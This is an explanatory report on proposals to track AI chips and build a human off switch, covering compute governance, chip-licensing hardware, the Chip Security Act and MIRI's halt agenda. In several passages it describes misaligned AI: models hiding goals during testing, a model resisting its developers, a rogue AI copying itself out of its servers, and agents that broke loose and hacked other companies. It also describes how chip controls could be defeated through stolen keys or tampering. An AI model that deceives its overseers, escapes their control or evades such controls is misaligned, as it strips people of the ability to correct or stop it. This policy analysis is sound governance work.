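# Moving AI chips into monitored facilities with a human off switch: a fallback to shutting down AI compute

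## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

Some researchers and campaigners want a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. If governments will not halt development now, these advocates support a smaller first step, which is to gather the specialised chips that AI depends on into buildings that inspectors can watch, and to make sure that humans can switch the chips off later.

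The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, is a leading advocate of the off switch. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the idea to a Canadian parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca). An off switch would give governments the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict AI severely if they ever found the political will, but building it would not itself shut anything down. MIRI hopes governments would then use it, and the *Summary* (2026) of its strategy research treats a long halt as the likely next step.

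*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for acting early. It says that even governments that doubt the danger can start tracking chips now, because they may otherwise lose the chance to intervene before they change their minds. Tracking chips requires less conviction than a halt, since a government need only think that it might one day want to stop AI development and recognize that it currently could not.

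### Four options, in order of cost

The easiest option today is to carry on and wait for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to change policy. But waiting leaves a government with no prepared way to act on the warning when it comes.

Requiring kill switches costs a little more. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research centre, defines these as mechanisms that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long had them. The engineering is easy for a company that controls its own servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told *Scientific American* that "you literally unplug a cable" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, September 2026).

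Consolidation, which means bringing scattered AI chips into monitored facilities, asks much more of owners and states. One version comes from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register and submit to inspection, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, guesses that it would add a few percent to chip prices and move the industry from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance. That guess covers paperwork and inspection but not the expense of moving hardware. MIRI's draft treaty, as described in its *Summary*, would require everyone with more than a small cluster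 to move their chips.

A halt would sacrifice the most, because it would stop frontier AI development everywhere for years and delay or prevent whatever medicine, science and profit the next models would have brought.

The options depend on each other. An off switch is useless to someone who does not know where the chips are. Feldgoise and colleagues put "where is the AI incident originating from?" first among the questions that an official must answer before ordering a shutdown, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of physically locating an AI agent among the ways such an order could fail. A company usually knows where its own servers are, but officials cannot count on knowing the location of an agent that has copied itself elsewhere or a cluster that its owner never declared. Kill switches alone therefore work only when the owner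 cooperates and the building is known. Vermeer thinks that they would have been enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026, but called shutdown on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

Monitored chips keep running until somebody decides to shut them off. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that people would have to decide when to use the switch, perhaps before they had all the information. Vermeer added that shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs, so even an owner with a very simple switch has reasons not to use it. The plan needs a warning that people recognise in time, which hardware cannot provide.

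How disruptive a halt would be also depends on monitoring. In the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) noted that the technical tools for verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres come back on, because inspectors could then tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes a similar point, that the machinery for a halt would also serve to restrict particular dangerous activities. The ranking of policies by how disruptive they are can therefore change. Each year of preparation makes a later halt less destructive, and waiting for a warning keeps disruption low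 only if somebody has already located the chips.

### Off switch and kill switch

A kill switch stops one AI system, one chip or one data centre. An off switch is the broader technical, legal and institutional capacity to impose a halt on demand, and it would include many kill switches along with treaties, inspectors and chip registers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies can turn off individual servers, but that no actual red button exists because strong AI systems run across many machines.

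Other writers use these terms differently. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the legal scholars Alexander and Simon (2026) define an off-switch as a reversible suspension that preserves a system's state, and a kill-switch as one that permanently deletes the system. Their distinction concerns what happens to a single machine, not the size of the apparatus. Reversibility also matters to officials, who will order a shutdown sooner if they can undo it.

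### Chips, computing and models

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point, costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000 and uses about as much power as an average American home. A data centre houses these chips in racks and supplies them with electricity and cooling. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

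Because newer chips do more work than an H100, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. The research group Epoch AI converts between chip models by comparing their top speed on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. It cautions that the unit does not perfectly reflect performance on real work. A treaty that counted chips this way would have the same imprecision.

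FLOP measures computing done rather than capacity held. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a model's training total shows how much computing it took to make. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need roughly 800 years to do that much, and 10,000 chips about a month. Developers therefore build enormous clusters, whose size makes them easy to notice.

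Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it. Inference runs the finished model. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, but serving a billion users takes many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving its products and research and development, which includes training. The same chips can do either job, so an inspector who counts them learns what their owner could train, but needs a further check to learn what the owner is training.

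Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Bourgon, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), acknowledged that the word has no standard definition. Bourgon has in mind a gap wider than the one between Einstein and an average person, and closer to the one between a person and a mouse or an ant.

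### Why chips, and not code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for controlling AI through computing. It compares the ingredients of AI (computing, data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds that only computing scores high on four properties a regulator would want.

Outsiders can detect large concentrations of AI chips. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published in January 2026. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and heat of large sites. A state could dig a data centre into a mountain and generate power inside, but somebody would notice the trucks delivering fuel. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 10,000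 advanced chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and 200,000 would need about twenty.

The holder of a chip can also exclude other people from using it, by disconnecting it from the network or the power if necessary. Only one user can use a given amount of its capacity at a time. Published data and algorithms have neither property, since anyone can easily copy them and no authority can recall the copies. As an example, Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Model weights are similarly hard to contain once a thief or an insider has taken them. Skilled people are scarce, but civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control them.

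Chips can also be counted, and inspectors can measure their specifications. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimates about 16 million were in operation. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, put almost three-quarters of the advanced clusters in the United States as of May 2025. These figures favour the proposal, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so inspectors would mostly be dealing with cloud companies. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks together used only about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by its median estimates, so a scheme that monitored only the leading developers would miss most of the chips.

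The last property is that few firms control the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The book's website estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chain. For now, a government that wants to track new chips has very few factories to monitor.

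None of this is permanent, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing, shrinks the cluster that a dangerous project needs. Sastry and colleagues also warn that small specialised models may be dangerous even if they use little computing, and that individual copies of a finished model run on so little hardware that finding them all would be extremely difficult. They propose regulating development as well as use, because training is when an AI project is large enough to detect. Developers could try to avoid inspection by spreading a training run over scattered machines, but so far this works poorly. The largest successful decentralised run that Astral Codex Ten knew of in July 2026 had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

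### Why people want a switch, and who doubts it

The main worry is loss of control over misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The argument is roughly that leading companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, but their methods do not let them reliably inspect what a model has learned to pursue, so a model that obeys in testing may still have other goals. If a system with the wrong goals is also far more capable than the people overseeing it, they will not be able to correct the mistake, so any control has to be in place beforehand. MIRI concludes that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods. In September 2026, several Anthropic researchers said that rogue AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, cite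 an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that had broken loose within OpenAI hacked other companies.

There are also reasons to want an off switch that don't depend on an AI going rogue. Bourgon argues that a system able to find cures for cancer could also design bioweapons, and that one able to repair software flaws could also exploit them, so states will want to know who holds the chips in any case. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026 out of concern about hacking and terrorism. MIRI expects that a state that fears a rival's superintelligence may attack first, and proposes verified limits as an alternative. Plan A also warns that a single company or government could end up with overwhelming power.

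Public concerns are broader still. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and lists electricity use, lost jobs and inequality among the possible reasons. These concerns may win votes for a slowdown, but they fit an emergency switch less well, because with a problem like unemployment there is no particular moment to press it.

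Some sceptics reject the worry itself because they suspect that AI companies talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investors. Bourgon answers that the heads of these companies held such views long before they ran the companies. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, adds that frightening regulators is a strange strategy for anyone trying to build a business. Both points are good reasons to think the companies' leaders are sincere, but they don't show that the leaders are right about the risk.

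Others doubt the remedy. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the switch metaphor is "reductive" for such a complex set of connected technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers the idea of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making one work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A would fail by its authors' own standards and would also destroy things the critic values.

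One of the most common objections to Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, was that its chip controls amount to a "global panopticon". Critics also called the plan's benefits speculative. The blog replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but leave most people alone, and that nobody expects the drastic parts to pass before the danger is plainer. Until then, it asks only for low-risk steps that governments can reverse. Registering chips seems to fit that description, but a remote halt less clearly does once two governments can each use it on the other's data centres. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through computing, list privacy threats and the concentration of power among its risks, and would exempt small-scale computing.

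## 2023–2024: the call to shut down large clusters, and switches built into chips

Before MIRI campaigned for an off switch, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down large clusters immediately. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and published an alternative in TIME on 29 March. He expected that a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and thought that learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would hardly matter.

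Yudkowsky's alternative was an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs. Governments would shut down all large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI developers use) and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. They would track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad. The rules would apply to everyone, including governments and militaries. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on biology and never on internet text, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters at all.

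The cap would also come down over the years to compensate for algorithmic progress. Suppose, for illustration, that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer working under a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took, could get results that once required 27 times as much computing. To keep capabilities where they were, regulators would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. After a few more years, the cap would be so low that clusters small enough to be hard to find could exceed it, so a cap on computing would eventually stop working unless research on better methods slowed down too.

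Of these demands, tracking chip sales is the one that survives in the later fallback.

### Enforcement by force

Yudkowsky also wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the ban building a cluster, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

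VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in an addendum two days after publication, explaining that the strike would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

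Critics who understood the proposal had a better objection. A nuclear power that receives this kind of ultimatum may well think it is a bluff. Even if it believes the threat, it has reason to defy it, because giving in once invites more demands. It would probably speed up its AI work and hide its data centres. The allies would then have to either back down with nothing gained or bomb a nuclear power. Critics added that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would surely be willing to try sanctions or cut off the supply of chips first. They also worried that a convincing but false report of a hidden cluster might start a war.

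Yudkowsky answered that vagueness is more dangerous. He argued that if the allies truly believe a cluster could kill everyone, they will attack it whatever its owner threatens, so the owner needs to know this in advance. He blamed unclear commitments for the start of both world wars. In an earlier addendum, he had argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who proposes one should admit the harm that force can do.

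This deals with miscalculation but leaves open what happens if the other country understands the threat perfectly and builds the cluster anyway. Yudkowsky conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Much of the dispute depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks it nearly certain without a ban, as Yudkowsky did, can rationally accept a substantial risk of nuclear war to prevent it, but a person who puts it at 5% and suspects that a strike would only delay the cluster should not. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

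### Chips that need permission to run

In early 2024, two reports described a gentler way to stop a cluster, using chips that keep working only while some authority approves. Neither called for a worldwide halt. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mainly wanted to stop smuggled chips from being useful in China. US export controls were hard to enforce and costing American firms sales, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed building some of the enforcement into the hardware. The same hardware could later help states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

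Many of the parts already existed. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. However, manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. It also noted that governments could require the features but leave them unused until a threat appeared, an approach very close to the later idea of an off switch.

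In a February 2024 report on computing power, Sastry and colleagues considered several ways to control chips. Designers could limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, which would make it hard to combine many small groups into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Cloud companies could enforce limits in their own software without changing the chips. More drastically, a chip could stop working when its licence expired, or run only when several parties had approved the job. As a precedent for shared control, they cite the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that more than one authorised person must open.

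Sastry and colleagues were wary of the drastic options, and thought remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. Hackers or a misaligned AI might take over a remote disabling mechanism and use it to cripple computers that people depend on. Anyone with a veto over training would hold enormous power, and would need sensitive details of each training run to use it sensibly.

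### How an operating licence works

CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block its use unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing.

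Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version in detail. It relies on digital signatures. The regulator keeps a secret private key and uses it to sign licences. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. Each licence is a small file with an identification number, the number of the one chip it is meant for, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The process then runs as follows:

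1. When the chip starts, it confirms that its manufacturer signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. This prevents the owner from loading a version without the licence check.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence. It checks the signature and the chip number, and checks that the licence's own number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and does no computing.
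4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The owner can request licences by email and carry them into a data centre that has no internet connection. In Petrie's example, each licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days of continuous work at roughly an H100's clock speed.

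To shut chips down, the regulator stops issuing licences. This works even when nobody knows where a chip is, but it is slow, because every chip keeps running until its allowance is gone. Shorter licences would speed up a halt but would also mean more paperwork and more accidental stoppages. Owners who expected a halt could also hoard licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue new ones only after a chip has produced signed evidence that it used up the old ones. Officials who needed to stop an AI system within minutes would still have to cut the power or have the operator shut it down.

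A regulator could withhold licences only from owners whose chips had gone missing or who had refused an inspection, rather than stopping every chip at once. This makes the mechanism useful for everyday enforcement and gives officials practice with it before any emergency.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

If a chip relies on a single security module, an attacker who disables that module can use the chip without restriction. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each would control a simple but necessary function, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie's aim was to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design could succeed even if someone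 unlocked a few.

Each block would need its own licences. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authorising body. That body signs a licence valid only for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it lets through. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and the block stops doing its part of the chip's work whenever the allowance is zero. Each random number is 128 bits long, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so an owner has practically no chance of reusing an old licence, even after the authorising body has issued trillions.

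The blocks would take up little room. A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block, some using different cryptography or none, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip.

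Petrie reports no prototype or simulation of the design, and took the size estimates from other engineers' published circuits. The argument that the blocks are secure rests on an analysis of likely attacks, without a test by people trying to break them. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate customers from using their chips. Each round of licensing would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which some owners may object to. The operator of an isolated data centre, for example, might worry about what else the data contained.

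### Old chips and stolen keys

Nobody can add security blocks to a chip that has left the factory. New AI chips take years to design, and longer to replace the old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace held and every new chip had the blocks from a certain date, chips without the blocks would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the old chips would still exist, and a tiny share of the millions already sold would be enough to train a model like GPT-4.

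The firmware version might work better. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features, and in April 2024 Petrie thought that an update could reach new and existing chips within a year. But owners would have to install it. Governments could order them to, or make it a condition of warranties and future purchases, but a smuggler or a hostile state would refuse. A firmware licence would therefore work best on the owners who pose the least risk, and physical inspectors would have to find the chips that hadn't been updated.

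Stolen keys are a problem even for new chips. A thief with the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences, and a thief with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that doesn't require a licence. In the security-block design, the public keys are part of the circuit, which protects them from tampering but prevents anyone from replacing them after a theft. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a single theft would unlock only some of them. Losing the keys is just as serious. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, so the keys need backups, which could also be stolen.

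Splitting the authority among several parties helps protect against theft, but it also changes who can order a halt. Suppose nine regulators hold keys and a licence needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys, and any four regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needs all nine signatures, theft becomes much harder, but any one regulator can shut down everybody's chips. The United States and China might each want that power over the other, but neither would want the other to have it. Engineers can build either rule, so governments would have to choose between them in a treaty.

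### Tracking before switching

By December 2026 the industry had made some progress towards tracking chips but hardly any towards licensing them. The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to fight smuggling. It would require exporters to check that advanced chips stay where they are supposed to be, using a method such as site audits, company attestations or location signals. To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

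The bill's supporters have deliberately avoided linking it to any off switch. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A campaign page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, responds that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only says the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning. A company could still add an operating licence voluntarily, though Nvidia plainly doesn't want to.

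People in the industry have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* recounts that Nvidia had by then announced technology that could meet some of them. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could track its chips, but had never put this in writing (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On 2 December, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain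 foreign customers. The next day Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that smugglers were indeed moving computers containing its chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to pass the Chip Security Act. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes, and expected a final text in December. Rehman, who has no legal training, found two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. It allows audits to be only "periodic", so those being inspected could remove incriminating items before the auditors arrived. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements.

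The bill's scope is a larger limitation for a worldwide off switch. The March text covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not track the chips in American data centres, which house most of the world's advanced clusters.

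## 2025: building the ability to halt before agreeing to halt

In May 2025, the month the Chip Security Act reached Congress, two MIRI researchers published a research agenda that gave chip tracking a much larger purpose. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a worldwide halt that might last decades, but concede that the consensus and political will for one do not exist. They therefore mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to Halt".

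The agenda represents the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not the whole institute. Most of it lists about 400 open research questions rather than a detailed plan. The questions Barnett and Scher mark as especially important include what an off switch would consist of and how the world would build it. They admit that plans for an off switch "currently don't have a concrete goal".

### A switch with several settings

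Barnett and Scher want the off switch to let a legitimate authority stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide for an extended period, such as decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a halt, while a switch held by the US government would depend on one president.

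The switch would have to shut down a particular dangerous system quickly and then stop anyone else from building another for years. Barnett and Scher observe that emergency measures against rogue systems already have many supporters, but that these measures alone would not give the field time to learn how to build AI safely.

Barnett and Scher suggest giving the switch levels, which could differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. If terrorists were using a model to design a pathogen, for example, officials might cut off access to that model and leave everything else running. If a model had started to resist its developers, officials might stop all training of similar models. The first version of the switch could cover the United States alone. Levels probably make the switch more usable, because officials will wait longer to act if they can only do nothing or close a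 whole industry. The danger is that governments will go no further than the lowest level. Barnett and Scher worry that after an emergency people will install "shallow, local patches" without addressing the underlying problem.

A full halt would have up to three stages:

1. **Acute risk mitigation** deals with an emergency already under way, such as a misaligned AI that has copied itself out of its developer's servers and is trying to gain power. Governments that decided to halt before any emergency could skip this stage.
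2. **A short-term pause** of months to years stops dangerous development while governments negotiate and build better ways to check compliance.
3. **A long-term moratorium** lasts for years or longer, until researchers have good reason to think that development can resume without catastrophe.

Who has to join the short-term pause depends on how far ahead American developers are. If they had a large lead, the United States could stop alone and use the time to negotiate. Stopping first would also be a sacrifice, which would help show that it took the danger seriously. If American developers had a small lead or none, China would have to stop at the same time. Barnett and Scher consider ways to concentrate more AI development in the United States, including subsidies, but note that some of these could speed up AI development. A drawback of the plan is therefore that it gives a government that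 wants to be able to pause alone a reason to race first.

During the moratorium, people could still use narrow AI systems in fields like biology and medicine. Countries might eventually develop advanced AI together, slowly, in a single supervised project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Barnett and Scher do not know how long this would take, because the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the safety problems. The rules would have to survive elections in the meantime. They say the arrangement needs to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later.

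They cite as precedents the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, but concede that neither is a close match. Comparable bans have often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be bringing in a lot of money and military contracts well before they think it must stop. AI would also need more intrusive monitoring, because the same data centres also do harmless work.

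### Three rival futures

Barnett and Scher compare the off switch with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the American government would race to build superintelligence and use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position no other country could effectively challenge. It could then shut down everyone else's AI projects. In Light-Touch, private companies carry on with little interference, roughly as they did in 2025. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

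They rated each future on four dangers. One of these, "bad lock-in", means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

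Barnett and Scher say these ratings follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios, so the ratings are their own judgement and don't come from a survey or model. They also list the assumptions that critics are most likely to dispute, including that alignment is hard and that states could reach enough consensus for a long halt. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would lower most of the ratings in the first column, and the off switch would lose much of its advantage.

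The table's top row describes an off switch together with a halt, which is a bigger problem for anyone using the table to defend the fallback. If governments build the switch and never use it, companies keep developing AI, and the situation looks more like Light-Touch, where the rating for loss of control is High. The table explains why Barnett and Scher want a halt, but it doesn't rate the switch on its own. It also rates war and extinction on the same scale, so readers who think one is far worse than the other will have to weigh the columns themselves.

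Securing model weights against theft, controlling chip exports and finding out what other countries can do would help a government that planned to win the AI race as much as one that planned to halt. If a national project merged the American developers into one, a later halt would also be simpler, because there would be fewer organisations to stop. This overlap makes it easier to gain support for the first steps, but it also means that a government could take many of them without intending to halt.

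### The parts list

In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and their colleague David Abecassis tried to set out what the off switch would require in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The paper begins with three capacities an authority might need: restricting training, inference and post-training (the further training developers give a model after its first and usually largest run).

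Which of these a government needs depends on when it acts. If nobody has yet built a dangerous model, a limit on the size of training runs may be enough. If someone has, the government must control who runs it. That is harder to police because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If modest post-training can make an ordinary model dangerous, the government has to watch much smaller clusters. A late halt therefore takes more work than an early one, even if the number of chips in the world stays the same.

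The three researchers then list 35 measures under six headings: locating chips, controlling chip factories, monitoring how people use chips, monitoring AI companies by other means, preventing the spread of models and secrets, and restricting research. They rate the technology for 15 of the measures as highly ready, meaning no technical hurdle remains. They rate 12 as medium and the other eight as low, meaning no working prototype exists.

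The measures graded high for readiness include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, espionage, and following the movements and affiliations of key researchers. Gathering chips into declared data centres gets a medium grade. Monitoring through the chip's own hardware gets a low grade, as do automated auditors, which are AI systems that could catch forbidden work without showing a company's secrets to a human inspector. A government that wanted a halt in 2025 would have had to rely on relatively intrusive methods, because several of the less intrusive ones did not exist yet. The paper's low grade for hardware-based location tracking is now out of date, because engineers have demonstrated a version of it on H100s.

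The measures fit together differently in different plans. In the plan the paper calls Last-minute Wake-up, world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. They then have to handle the emergency and set up worldwide chip monitoring almost at once. They would probably also have to ban research into more efficient algorithms, and if capable models had already spread, the monitoring might have to include consumer computers. Waiting for a warning shot without preparing would involve roughly the same steps.

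Another plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, would stop factories from making new AI chips. The paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so most of the hardware that a dangerous project would use may not exist yet. Rival states could easily check that a few dozen advanced factories had stopped, without needing to know what anyone was computing. The three researchers think this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips, but only if it starts early enough. It would be slow to work as an off switch, though, because a model that is already misbehaving doesn't need new chips.

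The paper has an appendix on emergency shutdown for that case. Authorities would first have to find the hardware running the rogue system, for instance by tracing its internet address. Shutting it down would be fairly straightforward if it had reached only a few data centres, but finding every copy might be impossible if it had spread across personal computers. To slow the spread, cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work websites could check that their customers are human, and public campaigns could urge people not to cooperate with the system. Stock markets and power grids would need circuit breakers so that one failure does not set off others.

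The last-resort measures are to cut off parts of the electrical grid, disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or release pervasive cyber weapons. The researchers are unsure whether even these would work. These measures would also do enormous damage to hospitals, water supplies and everything else that needs electricity, so a government would have to be very confident about the threat before using them. Keeping advanced AI inside known data centres would make anyone much less likely to have to consider them.

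### Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the halt itself

Two months later, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, calls a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". A footnote to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that worried governments might prefer to keep the option of a shutdown open for later, but says "We don't recommend that course of action". It describes the situation as already out of hand and expresses doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. The footnote adds that MIRI's governance team is still working on proposals for such governments.

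So the off switch is a second choice for the people best known for proposing a shutdown. Barnett and Scher also want a halt, but they put the switch first because they are writing for officials who are not convinced that a halt is necessary.

The book's proposal also covers much more than the switch does. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. They argue that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. Their draft treaty allows sixteen and describes this as probably safe for some time, which suggests that the numbers are rough.

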